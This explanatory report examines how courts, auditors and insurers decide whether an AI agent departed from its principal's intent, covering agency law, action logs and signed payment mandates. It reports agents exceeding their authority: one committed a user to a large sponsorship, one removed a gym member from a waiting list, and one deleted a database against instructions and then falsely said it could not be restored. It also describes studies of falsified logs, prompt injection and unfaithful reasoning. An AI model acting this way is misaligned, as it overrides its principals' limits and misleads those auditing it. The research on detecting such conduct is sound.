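# Deciding after the fact whether an AI agent departed from its principal's intent

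## What a claim of departure from intent involves

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan steps and act through tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card, without a person approving each step. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for and whose instructions it should follow. The provider is the company that builds or supplies the agent, and the deployer is whoever puts it to use, often the principal. People give these agents tasks in a few words and let them spend money, accept terms, change data and send messages. When the result is unwelcome, the principal may claim a departure, meaning an action outside what the principal intended, whether or not it breached the wording of an instruction. A court, an arbitrator, a card network or an insurer then has to decide whether the agent departed from the principal's intent.

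### The Davos sponsorship

Before going to bed one evening in January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a very small San Francisco startup, asked an AI agent to arrange for him to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent ran on Tasklet, made by the startup Shortwave. According to a March 2026 New York Times report, reprinted in The Star's *AI agents* (2026), it spent the night looking up people connected with the event, texting them and negotiating at length with a businessman in Switzerland. By morning it had agreed that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship, but he did not have the money. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend.

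The published accounts differ on facts needed to judge whether the agent departed from Heyneman's intent. In the Times account, he asked for a speech, and coffee with people he wanted to meet comes up only in the description of what the agent tried to arrange. In *Acting with AI*, a Stanford paper on liability for harm done by AI agents, Yao (2026) writes that he asked for a speaking opportunity "or at least meetings". This small difference matters somewhat, because being willing to accept meetings instead suggests that he did not want to speak at any price. The Times also describes the deal as contrary to his original instructions but does not quote them, so a reader cannot tell whether he had set a budget, ruled out payment or never mentioned money.

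In CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, Tasklet founder Andrew Lee gave a different explanation, that such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. This may be right, but it shifts part of the blame to the customer, which is clearly in Lee's interest. The size of the loss is also unclear. In an interview during the week of the Forum for *An entrepreneur’s 13 hours in Davos jail* (Hoffman, 2026), Heyneman said he had paid €1,800 for a roundtable, but the article does not mention the agent. That sum could be part of the €4,000 or a separate purchase.

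### Five questions in one complaint

"The agent did not do what I meant" sounds like one allegation. It contains at least five questions:

1. What did the agent do?
2. What instructions did it have?
3. What did the principal mean by them?
4. Was the agent's reading of them reasonable when it acted?
5. Who bears the loss?

In the Davos case, only the first question has a fairly firm answer, and even there the exact words matter, since "we would be glad to sponsor" and "we will pay 24,000 francs" commit a person to different things. The instructions are available only in competing paraphrases. It is easy to guess what Heyneman meant, since few people mean to buy something they cannot pay for, but that does not show that the agent could have known it. Whether the agent's reading was reasonable depends on the exact wording of the instructions, which nobody has published.

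The answers can also differ when every fact is known. Yao gives the example of a request to book the cheapest flight for a conference next week. Suppose the agent buys a non-refundable ticket with a nine-hour overnight stop because it costs €40 less than the direct flight. The principal meant the cheapest flight a reasonable person would take. The log is complete, nobody disputes the wording, and the principal is telling the truth. The agent departed from the principal's intent, but it also read the instruction as a sensible reader might have. A decider will side with the principal if the test is intent, but with the provider if the test is fault.

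The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system* describes a case from Australia that is closer to the opposite. A man asked his agent whether it was possible to move him to the top of the waiting list for a class. The agent removed the person in first place and reported that its user had risen from fourth to third. It described the removal as a test of whether the booking software checked who was cancelling, and it could not put the other member back. The principal did want to move up, so the result was in one sense what he was after. But he had only asked whether it was possible, and the agent has a weak case that it was reasonable to read his question as an instruction to remove another member.

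Evidence that answers one question therefore often does little to answer the next. A perfect record of a payment doesn't show what the buyer wanted. A mandate, a signed, machine-readable statement of what the principal authorised, is better evidence of the principal's instructions than of the intent behind them. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) makes roughly that complaint about Google's payment protocol. If the evidence doesn't settle a question, the outcome depends on which side had to prove it.

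### Three disputes

The same night's work by an agent can produce three separate quarrels, and each puts the weight on different questions.

The principal may seek compensation from the provider or the deployer for a badly built or badly supervised product. All five questions matter here. Yao proposes examining the single harmful step and checking the log for four things: whether a human set a goal, whether a chain of subgoals or tool calls connects that goal to the step, whether the step fell within the agent's permissions, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary without anyone confirming it, for instance by being irreversible or legally consequential. On this approach, the Davos sponsorship was probably an unauthorised means to an authorised end. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, who is hired for a result and chooses the methods. The hirer is generally not liable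 if those methods are wrongful. Responsibility would then fall mainly on the company that allowed the agent to negotiate without spending caps or a confirmation step, though any user who knowingly gave it blanket power to contract would bear a share. If the agent had instead replaced the user's goal with another one, Yao would treat it like an employee on a "frolic of his own", and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

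This is a workable way to divide a loss between user and developer, but it does not release Heyneman from the sponsorship. The contractor rule concerns torts (wrongs outside contract), and many independent contractors, such as estate agents and lawyers, can bind the people who hire them.

So the dispute between the principal and the third party that dealt with the agent needs its own rules. The Swiss businessman would argue from what he saw, and would not have to show what Heyneman privately meant or whether the software interpreted its prompt sensibly.

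The last kind of dispute is between an insured and an insurer, and the policy governs it. The insured has to show that the coverage trigger, the event on which payment depends, occurred. A policy that covers "agent error" and one that covers "unauthorised transactions" could treat the overnight flight differently, since the principal never wanted it but the agent made no clear error. American Express has already made a similar promise, though as a card benefit and not an insurance policy. CBS News quotes its promise to protect eligible customers who buy through specified agents from charges "related to AI agent error". Coverage under such wording will depend largely on whether a reasonable misreading counts as an error.

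A principal could quite consistently lose to the third party, recover from the provider and get nothing from the insurer.

### Why the third party may keep its bargain

Agency law, the body of rules on when one person's acts bind another, separates actual authority from apparent authority. Actual authority is the power to act on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, given what the principal has said and done in dealings with the agent. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that US courts often follow, apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that the agent may act for the principal and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did.

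If a shop owner privately forbids a manager to place orders above £1,000 and the manager places one for £1,500, the manager has acted without actual authority. The owner will normally still owe the supplier for the order if orders of that size are usual for managers and the supplier did not know about the limit. The usual justification is that the owner chose the manager, set the limit and could have told the supplier about it, while the supplier had no way to know what the owner had told the manager.

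The doctrine doesn't clearly favor either side in the Davos case. Heyneman let an agent write to strangers on his behalf, which is some evidence that it could speak for him, but weaker evidence that it could commit him to a five-figure sum. If the businessman knew he was dealing with a bot, he had good reason to check with its owner before counting on the money. If he thought he was texting Heyneman himself, the question is whether the messages count as Heyneman's own.

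The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that most US states have adopted with minor variations, though New York has its own statute. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a law firm's analysis, relies on the Act for contracts made by AI agents because it is so widely adopted. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program that initiates actions or responds to messages without an individual's review. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or looked at the terms, and a program can also form one with a human being. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. The drafters' commentary treats the program as a tool and generally holds whoever uses it responsible for the results. The drafters had simple programs in mind, but they foresaw that artificial intelligence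 might produce autonomous ones and left the courts to adapt the definition.

The Act's relief for mistakes is narrower than a disappointed principal might hope. Section 10, in the version in Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, lets an individual escape the effect of an error "made by the individual in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". The program must have offered no chance to prevent or correct the error, and the individual must promptly report it on discovery; the uniform text adds that the individual must deal properly with any goods or money received and must not have benefited from them. The typical beneficiary is a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 on a website with no confirmation page. A principal whose own agent blundered made no error in dealing with somebody else's program. In the Davos case the person who fits the description is the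 Swiss businessman. For everyone else the Act falls back on other law, including the ordinary law of mistake, which as a rule rescues a party from its own mistake only if the other side caused it or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the deal would be unconscionable. (A US state's law might not govern a deal with a man in Switzerland in any case.)

None of this amounts to a settled rule that agents bind their users. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, told investors in the registration statement for its public offering that it is unclear whether, and in what circumstances, an AI agent's actions create binding obligations for the user or the deploying enterprise (quoted in *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). Companies list risks broadly in such documents, so the statement is better evidence that the question is open than of how a court would answer it.

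### An agent that is not a person

Part of the uncertainty comes from the word "agent". In law an agent is a person, but an AI agent is not one, so it cannot owe a duty, own money or be sued. Courts and scholars can apply agency law to it only by analogy, as *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) proposes in its title.

The analogy with human agents is weak in two places. First, actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believed, and it is doubtful that software believes anything in the required sense. Whoever decides the claim must instead ask what a sensible reader with the same information could have concluded. Second, a human agent who exceeds their authority can owe compensation to the principal, and one who claims authority they lack can owe it to the third party. An AI agent cannot pay compensation, so the whole loss must fall on the principal, the provider or deployer,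 the third party or an insurer.

A defendant might instead try to use the gap to blame the machine. Air Canada did so after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement fare after booking. The airline called the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) recounts.

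California has since ruled out the argument by statute. Governor Newsom approved California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Where a plaintiff alleges that AI caused harm, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" it may not assert that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers users as well as providers, so if the gym had been in California, the man who wanted a better place in the queue could not have answered the displaced member by saying that his agent had acted autonomously.

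The change is smaller than it may sound. In its June 2025 analysis of an earlier version of the bill, the committee found no example of a defendant succeeding with this defence, and it stressed that plaintiffs would still have to establish every element of their claims. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, feared that courts would read it as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, meets that objection by expressly preserving evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. A provider facing Heyneman could still argue that his prompt invited the deal, or that he had given the agent power to commit him. It is also unclear whether the section covers contract claims. It refers to harm to a plaintiff and follows the state's general rule on negligence, whereas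 a businessman who sues for his 24,000 francs is claiming a price, and a user who replies that he never authorised the deal is raising an ordinary question of authority.

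## What action logs can and cannot prove

An action log is the time-stamped record of what an agent received, which tools it called and what followed. It is the obvious place to find out what the agent did and what instructions it had. Nobody has published the log of the Davos negotiation, which is largely why outsiders are still comparing paraphrases. Whether the log would have ended the argument depends on what its entries contain and who wrote them.

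### What an entry should hold

To take an action such as sending an email, an AI model produces text specifying a tool call. A program around the model, called the harness, runs the tool, returns the result to the model and usually writes the log. To be useful in a later dispute, each log entry should contain the input the model received, the tool and its exact arguments, the permission the agent relied on, the result, the time, and the versions of the model and software.

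A log can easily leave out an action's arguments. An entry that reads "email sent, success" doesn't show who received the email or what the agent promised in it. A working draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, lists seven minimum audit fields for agents. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that these fields include the action requested but not the details that give it effect, such as the recipient. In the Davos case, the missing details would include the 24,000 francs.

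Recorded versions matter because many parts of an agent change separately. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), which describes an experimental system for recording agent runs, lists prompts, tools, retrieved documents, the computing environment and model weights that change without notice. If the log omits the version of one of these, a party can blame that part for the bad result and nobody can check.

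| What the entry records | What it helps to settle | Who else may hold a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Input, including the request and any documents read | Whether the principal or some outside text prompted the act | The principal (for the request); the company running the model |
| Tool and arguments | What the agent committed the principal to | The bank, mail server or merchant that received the call |
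| Authority relied on | Whether anyone approved this particular act | A separate authorisation server |
| Result | Whether the act took effect | The other party to the deal |
| Time and order | Whether approval came before the act | Any system that handled the act |
| Versions of model, prompt and tools | Whether a later re-run tests the same agent | The provider |

People tend to neglect the right-hand column when they design logs. A copy there may count as an independent record, which is a record of the same events written by a party or system the agent does not control.

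### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Zhao's main proposal is a method for checking general claims such as "a person approves every external email". Before anyone opens a record, the auditor and the company agree on the policy and its version, the actions and dates covered, the records needed and who writes each of them, and the rule for deciding. The claim then receives one of three verdicts:

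- Contradicted, if the records show at least one genuine action that broke the policy. Where the breach consists of something missing, such as an approval, the record that should contain it has to be complete.
- Supported, if the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each one complied.
- Undecidable in all other cases, with the auditor naming the record that is missing.

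Zhao works through an invented example in which a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them. Under the firm's policy, a grant must cover every external email with an attachment. A grant is a permission, issued by a separate authorisation server, that names the recipient and the attachment. A signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out. The agent keeps its own log, the authorisation server logs grants, and the firm's mail gateway logs deliveries. The claim covers March 2026.

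The records for email tx-19 all match, so it complied. The agent's log includes a grant, and the server recorded a user called Alvarez approving it at 10:02:11. The agent sent the email three seconds later, and the gateway delivered it a second after that, to the right recipient with the right attachment.

Two days later the agent sent tx-23 to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window under Alvarez's account but no grant, and the server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no grant either. The email therefore broke the policy, which contradicts the claim for the whole of March.

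The records for tx-31 are worse. The agent's log names no grant and lacks the identifier that would link the email to entries in other systems, and the server's log for that hour disappeared in a storage migration. Somebody may have approved the email or nobody may have, so the verdict is undecidable. Zhao would report the lost log as a failing in its own right but not as proof of an unapproved email. (Whether a court should hold the gap against the firm is a matter for the burden of proof.)

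The example also shows that a policy breach is different from a departure from the principal's intent. Alvarez may have wanted tx-23 sent and thought that a click in the chat window was enough. Alvarez may also have approved tx-19 without reading the attachment. The logs establish that tx-19 had a valid grant and tx-23 did not, but Zhao states explicitly that even complete records cannot establish what the user understood or intended.

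A principal who complains about a single purchase has an easier task than an auditor checking a month of emails, because the principal needs the whole conversation but not a record of every action the agent took. If the principal had written that anything up to 25,000 was fine and the log lacks that message, a reviewer could wrongly conclude that the purchase was unauthorized, even if every surviving entry is accurate.

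### Why a verified log can be incomplete

Companies often offer signed or "tamper-proof" logs as audit trails. The techniques behind them work, but they protect less than the name implies.

A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and it changes if the data changes. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the previous hash, so h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂). If somebody later edits entry 2, h₂ changes and the stored h₃ no longer matches. A digital signature adds proof that the holder of a particular key signed the entries.

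Neither hash chains nor signatures give much protection against the person in charge of the log, who can edit an entry and recompute every later hash. The usual remedy is to give an outsider a recent hash, known as a checkpoint, because a rebuilt chain will not match it. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, presents a logging system for agents on personal computers and concedes that a user with full control of the computer could stop the logger and rebuild the log. That user is normally the principal, so a provider facing a claim has good reason to distrust the log too. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record and that no later check will detect it.

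Even a checkpoint cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. Zhao gives a short proof. Suppose a log contains two emails, both approved. In one possible history, the agent sent only those two. In another, it also sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log and its signatures are identical in both histories, but the claim that every email was approved is true only in the first. Any rule that uses only the log must return the same verdict in both cases, so it can avoid error only by returning "undecidable".

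The log kept by the invented firm's agent has a valid signature, but at one point it lists three emails where the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The gateway's record proves that the fourth email went out, but not that the agent sent it, since a person could have used the same account.

### Checking a log against an outside record

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what a log can reveal about its own errors when the agent itself keeps it. They added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding tool, and altered the tool so that it falsified the record as it worked. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The hash chain verified on all 28. Aider computed its hashes over the false text, so this half of the test demonstrates a result that was certain in advance.

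A harness can record events falsely, but it still has to call the model and act on the computer. Dai and colleagues therefore kept a second record outside the harness, logging every request to the model, every reply, every process started and every file changed. They then compared the two records, treating entries found only in the outside record as omissions by the harness and entries found only in the harness's record as inventions or rewrites. The comparison exposed all 28 falsehoods.

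This was the easiest of their tests, since they knew in advance what was false. In a harder one, they fixed the comparison rules before the runs and used a model from a vendor they had not tried before. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 clean records. On an earlier set of records, it caught 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 clean records until the researchers extended the list of harmless differences to ignore. They also gave a model the rules and asked it to insert a lie that the comparison would miss. The model failed in all 65 attempts with new text but succeeded in all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the record. The researchers then closed this gap with a one-line fix.

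Logs can be incomplete even when nobody is trying to deceive. SWE-agent, a research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model again, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar rejection left gaps in the logs of 19 of 28 unmodified runs in one set. The logs looked complete, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they had the outside ledger.

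Careful readers often miss alterations to a log. When Dai and colleagues gave single records to AI models, the best model correctly named the fault the agent had been working on in 91% of runs. But it noticed only 49% of altered records, and wrongly called 5% of clean ones altered. Panels of three human readers noticed 37% of altered records and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones. The humans were volunteers who knew the researchers, and trained investigators might do better. Still, an expert who is handed a log and asked what happened could give a correct and confident diagnosis without noticing that somebody had edited the record.

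These results may not carry over to a dispute about intent, because all the tasks were coding jobs of at most seven minutes and none involved a purchase or a negotiation. The comparison also does not check the prompts that the harness writes into its record, because no outside party witnesses them, and one of the inventions it missed was in a user prompt. The ledger can show what the harness passed to the model as the user's request, but not what the user typed. The request is often the most important line in the log for a claim of departure, so the principal should keep a separate copy of it. A signed mandate is a more formal way to do this.

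The ledger can also contain false information if the harness gives the model a false result. In one test, the researchers changed a failed result into a pass before it reached the model or the log of model traffic, so the log contained the false result too. Only the record of processes exposed the change, and it did so in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. Similarly, if a travel agent received a false price from its own software, the airline's record might be the only way to detect it.

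Whether a log counts as independent evidence depends on who the parties to the dispute are. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model company's stored copies of 708 calls and found that every one matched their ledger exactly. Such a match is valuable against a deployer who might have edited its logs, but worth less if the principal is suing the model company itself. The bank, the merchant or the other party to a negotiation is often a better source, though they will know only what reached them. The Swiss businessman's phone could prove what the agent offered him but not what Heyneman had asked for.

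The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement of AI safety research priorities, recommends that monitoring run independently of the agent and not rely on the agent's own reporting (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Current software falls short of this. Dai and colleagues audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had a log that only the software itself could add to, and the other thirteen had nothing comparable. AI models did the reading for this audit, and the human spot-checks did not cover this finding, but a second model from another company also found no framework with an independently checkable record.

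### Correct answers that the records do not support

Even when all the surviving records are genuine, an investigator, or an AI model reading them for the investigator, can reach a conclusion that they do not support. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, using 64 cases from a simulated bank where AI agents had carried out tasks such as paying bills.

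In one case, an agent read a bill containing an account number and then sent money to that account. Its log included a short note citing its source as "in-3", and a separate table showed that "in-3" was the bill. An investigator needs that table to say that the agent cited the bill. Otherwise, the bill is only a good guess, because "in-3" could refer to something else the agent had read.

Yun and colleagues removed the table and asked two AI models which source the agent had cited, allowing them to answer that the evidence was insufficient. That was the only justified answer in 28 of the 64 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it in two of them and named a source without sufficient evidence in the other 26. According to the full record, 22 of those 26 answers were correct. GPT-5.6 Luna named a source without sufficient evidence in 21 cases and was correct in 12 of them.

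One model was right in 22 of the 26 cases where it guessed, while the other was right only 57% of the time when it guessed. Nothing in either model's answers distinguished the correct guesses from the wrong ones. The researchers could calculate these rates only because they had kept the full record, which a decider in a real dispute would not have. Civil courts routinely draw inferences from incomplete evidence, and an 85% chance of being right would usually be enough, but the decider could not tell whether a model's guesses were that reliable. Agreement between the two models would not solve this problem. Both gave the same correct answer without support in 11 cases, but they could as easily give the same wrong one.

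Restoring the table helped a good deal. Sonnet then gave supported answers in 24 of the 28 cases and Luna in 21, though both still made some unsupported findings. A simple program that only matched text and looked up entries in the table gave the justified answer in all 64 cases, with or without the table. It seems better to use the program for questions like these and the language model for questions that need interpretation.

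Yun and colleagues recommend keeping the tool calls and results in order, along with the user's genuine request, the agent's notes (labelled as the agent's own) and the table linking its citations to records. The request matters because sending money to an account number the user typed is very different from sending it to a number in a stranger's document. Yun and colleagues removed the tables on purpose, so their study doesn't show how often real logs lack them. They also did not test human investigators.

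### The agent's own explanation

An agent's own explanation of why it acted is weak evidence, even though it is easy to get and usually sounds sensible. Most people ask for it first when something goes wrong.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. By his public account, he had told the agent to make no further changes without permission. It deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Asked to explain, the agent wrote that it had panicked when it saw empty results. It also told him that he could not restore the data, but he was able to restore it.

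Lemkin could test the agent's claim about restoring the data, and it was false. There is little reason to accept its claim about panic, which nobody can test in the same way. A model asked afterward for its reasons answers by continuing the transcript, and it may have no better access to what caused the earlier action than another reader of the same transcript. The instruction to make no changes and the deletion are better evidence than the confession, and database logs could establish the deletion without relying on the agent's account.

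The reasoning a model writes before it acts can leave out what drove the action. Chen, Benton and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), put hints to the answer into test questions and picked out the cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are old, and the rates for current ones could be quite different. Whatever the current rates, the researchers could spot the omissions because they had planted the hints, while in an ordinary dispute no one knows beforehand what drove the action.

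In 2026, Yun and colleagues made a small measurement that is closer to the work of agents. In a side experiment, they ran 54 banking tasks with malicious instructions planted in material the agent would read, and four runs led to unauthorised actions that they could link to such material. In all four, the agent left the planted text out of its listed sources for the action, although it had cited that text earlier in two of the runs. Four cases are far too few to estimate a rate. In the main study, they told the agents to list their sources before each action, but the list was missing in 18 of the 64 cases.

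An investigator can still use the agent's account to decide where to look. If an agent writes "the user has not set a budget, so I will accept", the investigator can check whether the user had set one, and the sentence at least shows that the subject of a budget came up before the deal. But a provider shouldn't be able to defend against a claim with the agent's statement that it thought it had permission, and a principal shouldn't win a claim because the agent apologised.

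### Running the task again with a different instruction

Because an agent can't reliably explain why it acted, an investigator may prefer to experiment. It seems simple to change Heyneman's wording to "don't spend anything without asking me", run the task again, and see whether the agent still agrees to the sponsorship.

Replay can mean playing back the recorded run using the model's stored replies. Seyedkazemi Ardebili built a system that does this, and in ten test scenarios it made no new calls to the model. Only two of the ten workloads that used tools ran to completion, because the system did not yet play back the tools' replies. This kind of replay is good for checking what happened, but it cannot test a new instruction, because the stored replies were responses to the old one.

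To test a change to the instruction, the investigator has to call the model again, and its output can vary even when the instruction stays the same. A single new run therefore proves very little, so the investigator needs to run both versions many times and compare how often the unwanted action occurs. Suppose the agent signs a paid deal in 12 of 20 runs with the original request and in 1 of 20 with the added sentence. That would be decent evidence that the missing limit made the difference, and a provider could also conclude that the deal was a foreseeable result of the original wording.

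Yun and colleagues tried an experiment of this sort on their one suitable case of an unauthorised action, re-running it twice with the suspect text removed and twice unchanged. The unauthorised action did not occur in any of the four runs, even with the text in place, so they could not tell whether removing the text had any effect.

Two unchanged runs were unlikely to be enough. If an agent makes a mistake in a fraction p of runs, the chance of not seeing it in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a mistake that occurs one time in five, two runs will miss it 64% of the time, and it takes 14 runs to bring that below 5%. Rarer mistakes, which are probably the ones that lead to disputes over good products, need many more runs.

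More runs do not solve the other problems. The provider may have updated or withdrawn the model, and websites change. The Swiss businessman will not repeat the negotiation twenty times, so someone has to simulate him, and the result depends on how they do it. Even a perfect experiment only shows how an instruction affects the agent. It can show that a clearer sentence would have prevented the purchase, but not that the principal meant the original sentence that way. Consistency across runs is not a sign of correctness either. Seyedkazemi Ardebili cites research on financial agents that found no detectable link between how consistently an agent made the same decision and how often it was right.

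### Legal duties to keep records

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. Zhao reports that, after an amendment in July 2026, this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Material from before the amendment often gives August 2026 as the start date for high-risk duties. According to Zhang, Article 19 requires the logs to be kept for at least six months.

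The duty would be of limited help in ordinary consumer disputes. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use, and an assistant that books flights or seeks speaking slots probably doesn't. Zhang argues that the Act was also written for a central provider that controls the logs, which fits poorly with agents that people run on their own computers. Article 12 requires recording but doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them, so a system could comply with a log kept entirely by its own harness.

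The United States has no federal equivalent, but a Senate bill would directly cover consumer agents that act for users on large online platforms. Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (AI AGENT Act, S. 5051) on 21 July 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, 2026). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill is still pending in committee. It would require real-time auditable records, among other duties, but does not settle how to divide losses when an agent acts without authorisation.

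Warner's June discussion draft in the U.S. Senate, which preceded the bill, had more detail on records. It would require the agent to keep real-time records of the actions it takes for the user and hand them over on request. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would have to identify or develop standards for auditable records. A right to obtain the log would be a significant gain for a principal who now depends on the provider's goodwill. But the draft makes the agent responsible for keeping the log and doesn't require anyone else to keep a second record. It also exempts records that the user has told the agent to delete, so a user who cleared the history for privacy reasons could later find that the only copy of the instructions was gone.

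## What recorded instructions prove about intent

Even a complete log can leave a decider with several instructions that disagree. People tend to think of the prompt as the instruction, but an agent may find its principal's wishes in at least five places:

- the prompt, meaning the request that started the task
- the earlier conversation, including the user's corrections and answers to the agent's questions
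- standing preferences, such as "aisle seat", which the user saved or the agent picked up from past tasks
- the system prompt, a standing text that the deployer puts ahead of every conversation and that users usually can't see
- permission settings, which control the accounts, tools and sums of money the agent can use

Recorded instructions and preferences vary as evidence of what the principal meant. When an agent books a trip, a preference the user typed last year is in the user's own words but was about a different trip. A preference the agent inferred from past bookings is only a guess about the user. The system prompt is in someone else's words, unless the deployer is also the principal.

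Web pages and emails that the agent reads during the task don't count as instructions from the principal. For example, the line "add travel insurance" on an airline's page reaches the model in the same stream of text as the principal's request, but it carries no authority from the principal.

### When instructions conflict

There is no settled ranking of these sources for AI agents. In October 2025, Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* noted that courts had yet to apply common-law agency principles to autonomous AI systems. Whoever judges an AI agent's conduct will probably borrow from how courts read contracts and orders to human agents. Courts start by trying to give every instruction some effect. Suppose a user has saved the preference "direct flights only" and then prompts the agent, "get me the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday". The agent can satisfy both instructions by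 buying the cheapest direct flight. They conflict only if there is no direct flight, and then the agent should ask.

Where the conflict is real, a specific instruction usually takes precedence over a general one. A user who wrote "never book through Heathrow" plainly had Heathrow in mind, while a user who wrote "book whatever is cheapest" may not have. A later instruction usually takes precedence over an earlier one, because principals can change their minds. These two rules can conflict, for example if the Heathrow instruction is a year old and the other was written this morning. Courts interpreting statutes tend to keep the older specific rule unless the newer one clearly replaces it. That seems right for a user who remembers giving the instruction, but less so for one who last opened the settings page a year ago. Recording when the user last saw a preference, as well as when they set it,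 would therefore help.

When the user's request conflicts with the deployer's limits, which one controls depends on who the principal is. If a company gives its staff an agent with a limit of $500 per purchase, the company is the principal, and an employee who types "spend up to $2,000" cannot expand the agent's authority. The company's limit still applies, even though the employee's instruction is later and more specific.

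If a company provides the agent to customers through a travel app, the customer is the principal. The company can still prohibit bookings above $500, and the agent should then tell a customer who asks for one that it can't do the job. But the company can only narrow what the agent may do for the customer. If the company's system prompt tells the agent to prefer partner hotels, the company can't later use that instruction as evidence that the customer wanted a partner hotel.

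### Permission to act and authority to act

Permission settings are often the easiest instructions to prove, but they are weak evidence of intent. If a user lets an agent use a card, that explains how a payment could go through, but it doesn't show that the user wanted that payment. The user may have meant the card to be used only for groceries.

An agent's permissions are usually less specific than what its user wants it to do. A typical email connection lets an agent send any message or none, and users often grant more access than a task needs because they dislike interruptions. In the Australian gym case, a flaw in the booking software let the agent remove another member from the waiting list, so its ability to do this is not evidence of what the user wanted.

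Similarly, a verified cryptographic signature does not establish that the account holder may bind an organisation, as Eberhardt and Habiba (2026) point out in *From Conversations to Commitments*. Their paper works through the case of an airline whose agent books hotel rooms for stranded passengers.

A setting is better evidence of intent if the user chose it for the task. Someone who raised a spending limit from $500 to $2,000 minutes before asking for a flight probably expected to spend more than $500. A refusal is even stronger evidence. If the user had blocked card payments and the agent paid by bank transfer instead, the provider would struggle to argue that the user wanted the payment.

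Payment law uses "authorised" in a different sense, which can cause confusion in a dispute. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a note on US law by the law firm Goodwin, explains that the rules on electronic transfers from consumer accounts presume that a transfer was authorised if the consumer gave the agent the credentials, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. For business payments, a bank that follows an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith can generally hold its customer to an order that nobody authorised. These rules divide losses between customers and banks, but they do not decide the user's claim against the agent's provider. Goodwin expects that claim to depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist.

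### A signed purchase, step by step

Payment companies want better evidence than a prompt and a saved card. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for agent purchases that relies on signed mandates. The first version had an Intent Mandate, which recorded the user's instructions to the agent, and a Cart Mandate, which confirmed a specific purchase.

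Version 0.2, which Google released in 2026, uses different names. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a Checkout Mandate now covers what the agent buys and a Payment Mandate covers how it pays. Each is "open" while it contains only limits, and "closed" once it refers to a particular cart. The old Intent Mandate roughly corresponds to the open mandates, and the old Cart Mandate roughly corresponds to the closed Checkout Mandate. Some recent papers still use the old names.

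The documentation includes sample data for a pair of limited-edition trainers. Suppose the user will be asleep when they go on sale. The purchase then goes like this:

1. The user describes the task. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate (this shoe, this shop, one pair) and an open Payment Mandate (this shop, up to $200).
2. A "trusted surface" shows the drafts to the user. This is an ordinary programmed screen, for example in a phone wallet, with no language model involved. The user approves with a fingerprint or similar, and the surface signs both mandates. They include the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them.
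3. The user leaves. When the agent has put together an order, the merchant signs a checkout that lists the item, price and terms.
4. The agent signs closed versions of both mandates with its own key. They contain a hash of the merchant's checkout, which ties them to that exact cart.
5. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the Payment Mandates and releases a payment token. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandates, and its payment processor checks the token.
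6. The merchant and the processor each sign a receipt.

If the user is present throughout, the merchant signs the checkout first. The trusted surface then shows the user the actual cart and signs the closed mandates, so the agent never signs on the user's behalf.

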